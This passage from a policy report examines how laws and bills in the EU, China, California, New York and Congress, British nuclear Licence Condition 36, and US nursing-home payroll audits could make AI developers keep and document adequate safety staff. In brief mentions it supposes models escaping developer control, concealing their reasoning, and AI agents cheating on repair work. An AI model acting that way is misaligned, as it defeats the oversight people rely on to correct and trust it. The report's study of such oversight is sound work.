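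The Code also covers the teams that test models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists what evaluators should have: enough staff, engineering help and computing power, suitable access to the model, and enough time, with at least twenty business days recommended. Staff numbers and time have to be considered together, because a developer could keep to the twenty days but cut its evaluators from ten to five, halving the total from 200 working days to 100. For most new frontier models, the developer should also bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate resources.

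### What the European Commission can demand

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. It can request documents and other information it needs to judge compliance. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, far more than it could save by shrinking a safety team.

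These powers don't include an express right to enter a developer's offices or interview its employees about a general-purpose model. The AI Office would have to ask in writing, for example, how many people reviewed alerts in March or how much computing power the alignment researchers used. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading information. Employees can contact the AI Office directly through an online reporting tool.

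A developer may have no records of its safety staffing when the AI Office asks for them. Measure 10.1 requires a developer to keep descriptions of its evaluations and safeguards up to date. The developer must also keep track of the processes and key decisions in its risk management, but it need not gather this information in one place until the AI Office asks. The measure does not list a staff roster or a table of skills among these records. A developer could therefore compile its first list of safety staff after cutting that staff, and the AI Office would have no earlier list to compare it with.

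The Code's reporting cycle has a similar gap. A signatory must update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, but it may skip the update if a model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed. It could therefore skip the update after losing half its alert reviewers, if the model stayed the same. The signatory would still have to reassess its safety framework if it had reason to believe it was no longer following the framework, but it makes that judgement itself.

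The AI Office needs its own skilled staff to ask good questions. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of this chapter said that the office's AI Safety unit should grow to 100 people. They also worried that nobody in the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They expected the chapter to cover only 5 to 15 companies, so a unit of 100 could assign several officials to each.

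Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta has, are not bound by Measures 8.1 to 8.3, but they must show by other means that they meet the Act's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, such companies may receive more requests for information because the AI Office knows less about how they work. This gives them some incentive to sign, though an unwilling company might prefer answering those requests to giving its risk managers a fixed place in the hierarchy.

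### China's link between staff and scale

Article 7 of China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which also cover algorithms that generate content, requires a provider to have professional staff and technical support suited to the scale of its service. The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities may inspect, and the provider must help them and supply data. If the provider refuses to correct a failing, they can suspend its updates and fine it up to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $14,000.

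Under this rule, a provider may have to hire more staff if use of its service doubles. But the amount of use is a poor measure of danger. A model that helps a thousand laboratories design viruses needs more expert supervision than a chatbot that writes birthday greetings for a hundred million people.

### American states and the promises developers write

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer is one that has a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe the developer's risk assessments, security and internal governance, among other things, but it need not state the number or skills of the people who do this work.

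Kodama and Chen point out that whatever a developer promises in its framework becomes legally binding, so the developer chooses how far the state can hold it to a level of staffing. A developer that promises to keep trained reviewers on duty at all hours breaks the law if it leaves a night shift empty. Most company lawyers would instead promise "appropriate personnel", which leaves it unclear when the developer has broken the law. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

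The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The round-the-clock team of 24 alert reviewers described earlier would cost $7.2 million a year. If a court treated a year without them as one violation, the developer would save over $6 million by breaking its promise, even after paying the maximum penalty. A fine also brings bad publicity, and a court might count many violations, but California would be relying on the developer to worry about both.

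SB 53 gives officials no right to inspect developers and requires no outside audit. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and, normally every three months, a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A sudden drop in the quality of these summaries might suggest that the people who wrote them had left, but an understaffed team could use an AI model to write a fluent one.

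The law's whistleblower protections may be more useful. They cover employees in California who are responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risk, and who may report serious dangers or breaches of the law to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Every frontier developer must notify covered employees of their rights. If everyone's job at xAI is safety, as Musk says, xAI should notify all its staff. A developer that notifies covered employees individually will have a mailing list that roughly identifies its safety staff, but SB 53 doesn't require it to disclose the list.

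New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to SB 53, but requires developers to have a more detailed framework and to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, whose officials already supervise banks and so are used to asking who manages a risk and whether they have enough help.

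An Illinois law, SB 315, introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, an overview by the lawyer Tam. An auditor can find that a promised team no longer exists, but if the audit concerns compliance alone, a developer that promised little can pass with few safety staff. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowers. California lawmakers have written SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern the organisations that verify or audit AI rather than the size of a developer's safety staff.

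### What Washington checks before a release

No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order directed agencies to create a framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance.

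The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that developers have no real choice about taking part. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) similarly says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Both may be right about the pressure on developers, who have good reasons not to annoy the White House. But a permission that exists only in practice has no published conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether officials ask about safety staff. The access in the June order is also to models rather than staff, and it lasts a month at most, which is too short to catch most resignations among reviewers.

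The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, is closer to this report's subject. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors.

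That deadline is for hiring an auditor, not for finishing an audit. If the contract is broad, the auditor could compare this year's safety staff with last year's and report the result to the board committee. If the company limits the contract to security controls, the auditor might never speak to any alignment researchers. In either case, no official can fine the company for ignoring the findings.

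### Evaluators in the building

Bills in Congress would give officials more power. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work within AI companies and test models before any internal or external use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, also lists civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs wants a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise".

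An evaluator who worked in the building would notice that staff had left long before an annual auditor did. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, require a company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and this power could become a staffing rule. Hashim values it as a way to forbid fully automated AI research. To enforce it, CAISI would have to specify a level, such as one qualified person for every fifty research agents, and its evaluators could then check whether the company met it. The drawback is that most of the draft would take effect only after 18 months.

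Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed evaluators inside companies, but independent ones. His outline of possible legislation, published on 30 November, would give them "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. It would also let the government block models that failed independent safety tests. An evaluator with an employee's access could check, without a formal request, who had left the biology team.

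His company had earlier circulated a more cautious bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays its main terms. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on their results. They would have 72 hours after an assessment to report any imminent danger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

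Because the evaluators would assess the developer as well as its models, they could examine its staff. But the government could rarely act on their findings. Half a safety team can leave without making a disaster imminent, so the government would have to wait until the shortage had helped to cause an emergency. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The case for a high threshold is that officials could use a broad power to block models for political reasons or out of excessive caution. A smaller sanction, such as an order to fill the vacant posts, would address most of that concern.

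The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. Shutting a system down depends on people who know how to do it and are available when the order arrives. An inspector could test this with a drill before any emergency, if the final rules allowed one.

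### Licences, verifiers and charters

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would require a licence before an advanced model is released. Independent verification organisations, not government testers, would do the checking. A licence is well suited to a staffing condition because an official can attach terms to it and revoke it if the developer stops meeting them. Hashim and colleagues mention no staffing condition in the bill.

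Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer would publish a framework on nine topics, including internal governance practices but not the number or skills of its staff. Each year it would hire an independent auditor to check that it was following the framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also face an assessment by a licensed verifier of whether their framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. That assessment might lead the verifier to examine staff.

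Suppose a very large developer's framework promised that "staff review serious alerts", and the developer cut the reviewers from 24 to 8. The developer would probably pass the compliance audit, because staff still reviewed alerts, but the licensed verifier could conclude that eight people were too few. The verifier would have some reason to put this in writing, since it could lose its licence if the models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act.

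The bill would make the verifier's job harder by defining protection as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that eight reviewers are enough because its model would save so many lives in medicine, and the verifier would have to weigh that benefit against the risk. The bill is much more exact about the verifiers' own staff, whose technical qualifications they must submit to get a licence.

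Officials could also make the rules on developers more exact. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and these requirements must address at least the nine topics. A regulation on governance could require a table of safety posts. Developers might object that this exceeded the rulemaking authority, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) calls "narrow".

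Trahan has since revised the bill, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it with her, has not yet formally supported the new version. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new version would widen incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Such an audit would have to find out how many people still supervise that work. Hashim and colleagues say the revised bill would let the government block dangerous models but contains no binding federal safety standards. According to PRIA, a service that summarises bills, the earlier version set penalties of up to $10 million and ten years in prison for defying an emergency order.

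The proposal with the most frequent check on the whole company is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is still an outline rather than a bill. It borrows from the supervision of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company would need a charter to operate and would have to get it reapproved every ten years. The company would have an independent chief safety officer who reported to the board, and a technical safety specialist on the board. Every quarter, its executives would certify its safety and compliance under penalty of perjury.

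That makes forty certificates between reapprovals. Their value would depend on the wording, because an executive can honestly sign that the company "takes safety seriously" after losing half the safety staff, but would commit a crime by signing that 24 trained reviewers were on the rota throughout the quarter when there were 15. The chief safety officer could supply that figure and would have less reason to inflate it than the head of research. The outline doesn't yet define an AI company. It also includes plans to break up technology firms and put union representatives on their boards, which will draw opposition unrelated to safety staff.

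None of these proposals is likely to become law quickly. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation. The law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), predicts pressure for a law on frontier models but says the law's scope and timing are uncertain.

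### The rules side by side

For the bills and outlines, the table gives the terms that their sponsors or press reports have described, which may change.

| Rule and status | Condition on safety staff or resources | Who checks, and with what access | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Annex VII; postponed, not for frontier models | Documented resources and responsibilities; notice of intended changes | Notified body; premises, information, periodic audits | Fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; loss of certificate if the product fails |
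| EU Code of Practice; voluntary, with the Act behind it | "Appropriate" people, money, information and computing power | AI Office; documents, answers, access to the model | Fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| China's algorithm provisions; in force | Professional staff suited to the scale of the service | Cyberspace Administration and others; inspection and data | Suspended updates; fine up to 100,000 yuan |
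| California SB 53; in force | Only what the developer promises in its framework | Attorney General; published framework, reports, whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord; voluntary | Internal controls and a board committee | External auditor hired by the company | None in law |
| Federal pre-release access; voluntary on paper | None published | Government testers; the model, for up to 30 days | None published |
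| SAFE AI Act; discussion draft | Possible required levels of human oversight | Government evaluators inside the company | Civil penalties; blocked release |
| MONITOR Act; announced | None reported | Independent verification organisations | No licence, so no release |
| FRONTIER Act; under revision | Governance practices; staff could be added by regulation | Yearly auditor; licensed verifier for very large developers | Blocked models; penalties for defying emergency orders |
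| Anthropic's draft bill; circulated | None reported | Registered evaluators; periodic assessment of developer and models | Blocked model if a disaster is imminent |
| Jayapal's charter; outline | Independent chief safety officer; safety specialist on the board | Charter authority; quarterly certificates from executives | Perjury charges; refusal of reapproval |

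## Recording the approved organisation and controlling changes to it

No AI law in force requires a frontier developer to record the safety staff it had when it was approved, or to justify a cut before making it. Every British nuclear site licence requires the operator to do both, under Licence Condition 36, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces. The condition dates from 1999, after years of job cuts in the industry, and operators' mistakes in those years explain much of what ONR now looks for.

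### Job cuts at Dounreay and British Energy

In May 1998 a digger cut through a power cable at Dounreay, a nuclear site on the north coast of Scotland, and the area where staff handled nuclear fuel lost power for 16 hours. The Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear sites, began an audit with the Scottish Environment Protection Agency on 1 June. According to Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament, the audit's remit included the effects of "contractorisation", or handing work to outside firms. The auditors found no immediate danger. However, The Irish Times' *`Chronic problems' at nuclear plant* reported that they judged the management team so weakened that it was not in a good position to decommission the site.

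According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the main conclusions were that Dounreay had taken on more contract staff, lost experienced workers and blurred the responsibilities for safety. Hansard (1998) records that the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, published an action plan on 30 November. The audit made 143 recommendations. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the operator had dealt with 89 of them by the time the regulators issued their final report, and that some of the others, about decommissioning and waste, would take decades.

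The next audit dealt with staff cuts directly. British Energy, which ran nuclear power stations in England and Scotland, was privatised in 1996. It had cut just over 1,000 jobs by January 2000, according to a minister (Hansard, 2000). In spring 1999 inspectors from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, visited its two operating subsidiaries. Their report is public in the United States because the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American campaign group, filed it with the US nuclear regulator to oppose the sale of a reactor to a company that British Energy half owned.

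Both subsidiaries had planned their cuts assuming that a private company would have less work. At the English subsidiary, work did not fall as expected. At the Scottish one, planned work fell, but unplanned work was much higher than managers had predicted. The English subsidiary filled the gap with contractors, including people it had recently let go, and the remaining staff had to spend time supervising them. At both companies, some people worked a lot of overtime and did not report all of it.

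The English subsidiary had no formal process for working out the minimum skills it had to keep, so it was cutting staff without knowing how far it could safely go. In several key areas it had come to depend on a single expert. The inspectors welcomed the Scottish subsidiary's register of posts that needed qualified people, but the subsidiary had no formal criteria for deciding who was qualified and no procedure for removing people who had stopped practising a skill.

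Both companies already had a procedure for managing change. Inspectors had found it generally acceptable in 1997 and early 1998, though they had some doubts about how managers applied it. The audit confirmed these doubts. A manager might first agree that someone could leave only once a trained replacement was in place, then weaken this to a promise to "provide training", with no deadline. In some cases managers signed the approval after the person had left. A regulator could likewise approve an AI developer's written procedure and never learn that its managers were bypassing it.

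The inspectorate required British Energy to stop its planned staff cuts until it could show that its workload forecasts were reliable and that its change procedure would not harm safety. Each subsidiary also had to record the skills it needed and produce an action plan within four weeks. The inspectors thought the problems were significant over the medium to long term but did not threaten the reactors' immediate safety. Staff cuts at an AI developer would probably be similar, since few would make a model dangerous immediately.

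The audit's findings were published in January 2000 with 103 recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure*. Regulators had already added Condition 36 to all site licences in August 1999, three months after the last British Energy visits. Laurence Williams, the chief inspector, told a parliamentary committee that job cuts and outsourcing had put pressure on all the nuclear companies, and that the condition would help his inspectors control the changes, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The UK government also listed staff reductions and the shift to contractors among its main nuclear safety issues in a report under an international safety convention. The new condition therefore shouldn't be credited to either audit alone.

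### Licence Condition 36, clause by clause

ONR's guide for inspectors, *LC 36*, reproduces the condition's six clauses in full. The first requires the operator to "provide and maintain adequate financial and human resources" for safe operation. It gives no figure for what is adequate, but the duty is continuous, so an operator whose staff become inadequate is in breach whatever the reason, whether redundancies, resignations or a growing workload. By contrast, the EU's Annex VII procedure requires notice only of intended changes.

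The second clause requires the operator to have adequate arrangements for controlling any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. The operator writes these arrangements, but under the third clause ONR can demand any part of them for approval. Under the fourth, the operator cannot alter an approved part without ONR's permission, so it cannot loosen an approved procedure on its own just before a round of redundancies.

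The fifth clause requires the operator to classify changes by their significance for safety and to justify them in writing. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) gives four example categories.

| Category | Possible result if the change goes badly | Examples | What ONR expects of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction in safety, with possible effects beyond the site | Merger or sale of the operator; large-scale outsourcing of an important safety function | Obtain ONR's formal agreement first |
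| 2 | Significant reduction, affecting much of the site | Significant cut to a team with a safety role; new shift patterns | Notify ONR in writing at least 20 working days ahead, and wait if ONR wants to review the change |
| 3 | Minor reduction, affecting one plant or department | Small cut to a team | Justify the change in writing and enter it in a register that inspectors sample |
| 4 | Little or no effect | Staff leaving when a project ends | Enter the change in the register |

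The operator must classify a change by what would happen if it planned or carried out the change badly, without any credit for its precautions. A developer that wanted to replace twenty safety researchers with AI agents would have to classify the change as a large staff cut, even if it expected the agents to do well, and then use its evidence about the agents to justify the change. The written justification for a change in any of the top three categories normally includes the reasons, a risk assessment and a plan for carrying out the change. For the top two, the operator needs a more detailed risk assessment, a list of what must be in place first, and indicators, such as overtime, that would show if the change was going wrong.

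Under a rule like this, it would have mattered much less whether OpenAI had "disbanded" its Preparedness team. ONR's examples for Category 2 include a significant transfer of key safety responsibilities. The reported move of responsibility for biological risk and cyberattacks to senior staff in other teams would probably qualify. If the change took effect at the end of July, OpenAI would have had to notify its regulator by early July.

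The sixth clause allows ONR to direct an operator to halt a change, and the operator may not then resume it without ONR's consent. ONR expects to use this power rarely. It relies mostly on the agreements and notice periods in the table, which are administrative arrangements that operators write into their procedures and have no formal legal basis of their own. Operators still have good reason to respect them, because ONR can halt the change and because the second clause requires operators to follow their own arrangements. ONR also expects an operator planning redundancies to talk to it before any statutory consultation with staff begins.

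A regulator cannot order an expert to stay in a job. When an expert resigns, the operator can appoint an equally qualified replacement without using the change procedure. If someone is absent for more than four weeks, ONR expects a formal assessment of the risk, and it suggests using the change procedure to assess long-standing vacancies as well.

In 2021 Sellafield, the UK's most complex nuclear site, agreed to reduce its workforce from 11,600 to 9,100 over a decade, but it abandoned the cut before making it. Dunton (2024), in *NAO*, reports the National Audit Office's finding that the site's bosses dropped the plan because they feared for safety. They might have done so even without Condition 36, but a cut of more than a fifth would have been very hard to present to ONR as a minor change.

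### How an operator builds a staffing baseline

An operator can't classify a staffing cut properly unless it knows how many people it needs. The staffing baseline, which the industry calls the nuclear baseline, is meant to establish this. *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025), from the regulator ONR, describes it as a formal expression of the "people safety case". The baseline has to demonstrate that the operator has enough suitable people, and later changes can be compared with it. The industry's own guide, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), explains how to build one.

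The operator starts by listing everything it does that could affect safety, either immediately or years later. The list should include writing safety cases and supervising contractors as well as running the plant. The operator then works out which roles these activities require and what skills each role needs. One person can hold several roles if they have time for all of them, but nobody should oversee an activity they carry out.

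Deciding where the list should end can be hard. ONR wants it to continue down to the level at which work no longer affects safety. It rejects a cut-off at supervisors, because the people below them maintain the plant and staff the control room. But the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum points out that the canteen could arguably be included, since it feeds people who do safety work, and that such a long list would draw attention away from the roles that matter most. Elon Musk's claim that safety is everyone's job at xAI raises the same difficulty. The Forum's test is whether action or inaction in a role could affect safety, directly or indirectly, and xAI could apply that test to its engineers.

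Next the operator sets a number for each role. An established operator can use experience. If a team of ten has kept up with its work for years without long backlogs or heavy overtime, ten is probably enough. A new organisation has no such record, so it can use figures from similar plants or analyse the work from first principles. ONR considers it impracticable to analyse every task in detail, but it won't accept the current headcount as proof of its own adequacy. The number should be higher than the minimum crew that could keep a plant safe for one night. The Forum says the baseline should describe a "fully capable organisation", able to sustain normal work and deal with foreseeable emergencies.

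The operator also has to allow for time that people don't spend on safety. It uses a "utilisation factor", the proportion of working time left after leave, training and sickness. If someone has other duties, the operator must reduce their availability for safety work accordingly.

The operator then looks for weak points, such as a job that only one person can do, a group of people close to retirement, or heavy reliance on contractors. The Forum gives an invented example of a team with nine required posts and twelve people, counting from the rows of its table (the printed totals, 14 and 15, do not match the rows). The team is overstaffed by headcount, but all three extra people work on policy and strategy, where the baseline requires only one person. The safety manager and the senior engineers are about to retire, and the operator has no plan to replace them.

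Finally, the operator decides which skills it must keep within its own organisation. ONR expects it to have enough expertise to remain in control of safety at all times. This includes being an "intelligent customer", able to specify what outside firms should do, supervise them and judge the results. Contractors who work as part of the operator's own organisation can count towards this capability, but most people hired for a single project can't. British Energy's Scottish subsidiary fell short in some areas, where it could not make safety decisions using its own staff's expertise.

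### How small cuts add up

Suppose an AI developer has safety work that takes 12 person-years every year. After leave, training and sickness, its safety staff are available for 80% of their working time, and they spend a quarter of that on product work. Each post therefore supplies 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 person-years of safety work, and the developer needs

12 ÷ (0.8 × 0.75) = 20 posts.

If it had simply hired one person for each person-year of work, its 12 people would have done only 60% of what was needed.

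Now suppose that the developer makes three cuts of two posts each, a few months apart.

| Posts | Safety work supplied (person-years) | Share of need |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.0 | 100% |
| 18 | 10.8 | 90% |
| 16 | 9.6 | 80% |
| 14 | 8.4 | 70% |

Each cut on its own might count as a small reduction in a team, which is one of ONR's examples for Category 3. The developer would have to justify it in writing and enter it in the register, but would not have to notify the regulator in advance. A single cut of six posts would probably be a significant reduction, so the regulator would get at least 20 working days' notice. ONR calls splitting a large change into smaller ones "salami slicing". An operator might do it on purpose, but it could also happen because three managers each made a saving that seemed reasonable.

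The baseline helps because the developer has to compare the third cut with the original 20 posts instead of the 16 that were left. ONR tells inspectors to search the register for linked changes that the operator should have assessed together. It also expects operators to regularly review the combined effect of their changes and to choose the higher category for borderline changes.

The developer could lose even more capability without cutting any posts. If product work grew from a quarter to half of its staff's available time, all 20 people would supply 20 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 person-years of safety work, less than the 14 supplied after the cuts. ONR therefore tells inspectors that filled posts are not enough, and that they must confirm the people in those posts can realistically do the work to the required standard and have the capacity for it. Warning signs include growing backlogs, excessive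 hours, unfunded improvements, and people who have been in post for a long time without becoming fully qualified.

A smaller safety workload could also justify a smaller team. If automation reduced the work needed from 12 person-years to 8.4, the remaining 14 people would be exactly enough. But the developer would have to show this before the cuts, and British Energy's forecasts are a reason to ask for evidence that the workload has already fallen.

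### What an AI developer's baseline could list

ONR wrote its guidance for nuclear sites, so anyone who drafts an AI baseline from it has to reason by analogy. Six functions would probably cover most of the safety work that an approval depends on.

| Function | Roles to record | Can the developer justify the number today? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | People who design and run tests for each kind of dangerous capability | Yes, for tests it already knows how to run |
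| Misuse monitoring | Trained reviewers on each shift; engineers who maintain the filters | Yes, from the number of alerts and the time each takes |
| Security | People who protect model weights, watch the networks and repair weaknesses | Partly |
| Incident response | People on call who are able and authorised to stop a model | Yes, for basic cover |
| Alignment research | Researchers for each problem on which the safety case relies | No, beyond the tasks it has promised to do |
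| Independent challenge | Reviewers who had no part in writing the safety case | Partly |

The developer can calculate how many evaluation posts it needs from the number of models it releases. If it releases six models a year and each takes 130 person-days to test, it needs 780 person-days, or three person-years of 260 weekdays. If each post provides 0.6 person-years of testing a year, the developer needs five posts. If it doubled its releases, it would need ten. This calculation covers only known tests, so the developer should add posts for people who invent new ones, though it would have less evidence for how many to add.

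The minimum staffing for incident response can also be calculated. OpenAI's most serious monitoring alerts page three teams. If nobody should be on call more than one week in four, each team needs at least four people who can make the decision, or twelve in total. A drill could test whether twelve is enough.

Security staffing needs are harder to estimate. A developer can count the shifts it has to cover and its overdue repairs, but nobody can calculate how many people it takes to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. The developer could use figures from similar companies, as new nuclear operators do, but those companies may be understaffed too.

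The number of alignment researchers is the hardest to justify, because there is no clear way to tell whether their work has succeeded. The developer could still write down which problems its safety case depends on and who is working on them. An entry might read "three researchers able to test whether the model conceals its reasoning, at least two of them employees". A regulator could check this without knowing whether three was the right number, and would have good reason to ask questions if the number fell to one.

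The developer can estimate the hours needed for independent review of each safety case, but it is more important to check who does the reviewing. A post like OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety would raise questions under the nuclear rule against overseeing your own work. ONR lists demoting the head of safety from the board or executive team as an example of a risky change, because the members lose an independent and authoritative adviser. A developer might reply that one executive responsible for both research and safety can settle disagreements faster. The regulator could accept that if somebody else had the authority and time to challenge the executive's decisions.

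A developer could treat AI agents in its baseline much as the nuclear industry treats outside contractors. The industry leaves most project contractors off the list but includes the employees who supervise them. A developer whose agents repair known faults could likewise list the people who choose the faults, check the results and notice when the agents cheat. It should also record how much computing power each research team needs.

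### Baselines for a company that keeps changing

Developers could object that a baseline suits a reactor, which does much the same work for decades, but would keep an AI company from reorganising even though its research changes every few months. The objection is serious because a rule that discouraged every reorganisation would also keep bad structures in place. OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams, for example, may have been an improvement, as its chief research officer argued.

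Nuclear sites change too, though usually more slowly. An operator needs different people to build a plant, run it and take it apart. ONR accepts that a single fixed baseline may not suit all these phases, so the operator can have a baseline for each one, with "hold points" at which the operator confirms that it has the right people before the next phase starts. ONR also recognises that a new organisation may not be "right first time", and wants the organisation's change procedure to be flexible enough to help it develop.

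An AI developer could have separate baselines for training a model, using it inside the company and selling it to the public. It might need five evaluators for an ordinary model but fifteen for one that could help someone make a biological weapon, and it could not start the next stage until it had them. OpenAI reports that its models already have to pass a safety review before each new stage, so it could check its staffing at the same time.

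Most changes would need little paperwork. A developer could replace one qualified reviewer with another without notifying the regulator. If a change had no real effect on safety, the developer would only have to log it. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, can shorten the 20-working-day wait for a Category 2 change by telling the operator in writing that it does not intend to review it.

Four weeks would still be too long after a security breach, when a developer may have to move ten engineers to urgent repairs that night. ONR's guidance allows temporary changes with a fixed duration and a plan for ending them. An AI regulator could go further and let developers report an emergency change the day after making it. The regulator would need to define emergencies narrowly, because British Energy's managers also approved changes after making them.

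The pace of AI development is a bigger difficulty. Nuclear projects move slowly enough for the regulator to learn how an operator behaves. ONR usually wants a new operator to have used its change procedure for about 12 months before the licensing decision, but a frontier developer may release several models in that time. A government that planned to license developers could reduce the delay by asking them to keep baselines now, before any approval depended on those baselines.

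A developer that was short of staff might also be tempted to lower the baseline. If it needed 20 people and had 14, it could record 14 as the number it needed. To guard against this, ONR tells inspectors to check that the operator has shown, not just assumed, that its organisation is the right size. An AI regulator could also keep every earlier version of the baseline and require a written reason for each reduction. The developer could support a reduction in alert reviewers with workload figures, but for alignment researchers the regulator would often have to decide whether it believed the explanation.

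## Counting staff, money and computing power

A staffing baseline records how many people an operator needs. A regulator can find out how many it has by asking, as the US government did with nursing homes for years. The government then began collecting the homes' payroll data, so researchers could compare those records with the staffing levels managers had reported.

### From self-reports to payroll in US nursing homes

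The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency responsible for those two public health insurance programmes, publishes the staffing of about 15,000 nursing homes so that families can compare them. Until 2018 it relied on figures the homes reported themselves. According to *CMS Use of Data on Nursing Home Staffing* (2021), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, each home supplied these about once a year, for the two weeks before an inspection. A manager who could guess when the inspectors would come had good reason to schedule more staff for those two weeks.

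The replacement, the Payroll-Based Journal, has been compulsory since July 2016. Nursing homes must submit data within 45 days of the end of each quarter, according to CMS's *Staffing Data Submission Payroll Based Journal (PBJ)*. For each day, a home reports the hours it paid each person to work, the person's job, and whether they are an employee or a contractor.

CMS's *Electronic Staffing Data Submission Payroll-Based Journal Long-Term Care Facility Policy Manual* (2025) rules out many ways of inflating the total. A home can't count meal breaks, leave, training or nursing work done off site. If an aide spends 5.5 hours of a shift caring for residents, an hour cooking and an hour cleaning, only the 5.5 hours count as care. A home can't report more than 22.5 hours in a day for one person, and since August 2026 the software has rejected entries over that limit even when the home spreads the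 hours over several linked staff numbers.

CMS divides the hours by the number of residents, which it takes from clinical assessments that homes submit separately, so a home can't improve its ratio by entering fewer residents in the journal. According to *Medicaid payment rates and nursing home staffing levels across ownership types*, the national average in 2022 was 3.76 hours of nursing per resident day, and a tenth of homes had less than 2.79. At the average, a home with 100 residents provides 376 hours of nursing a day. CMS also calculates an expected staffing level for each home from how much care its residents need, though it has no formula for the right number of nurses.

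CMS first sets aside improbable figures, such as fewer than 1.5 or more than 12 nursing hours per resident day. Auditors then ask selected homes for their payment records and compare these with the reported hours. Between April 2018 and March 2019, they audited an average of 390 homes a quarter, about one in forty. In 10% to 19% of those audits, depending on the quarter, the reported hours per resident were wrong by roughly 4% or more. Since January 2019, a home that fails an audit has dropped to one star out of five for staffing.

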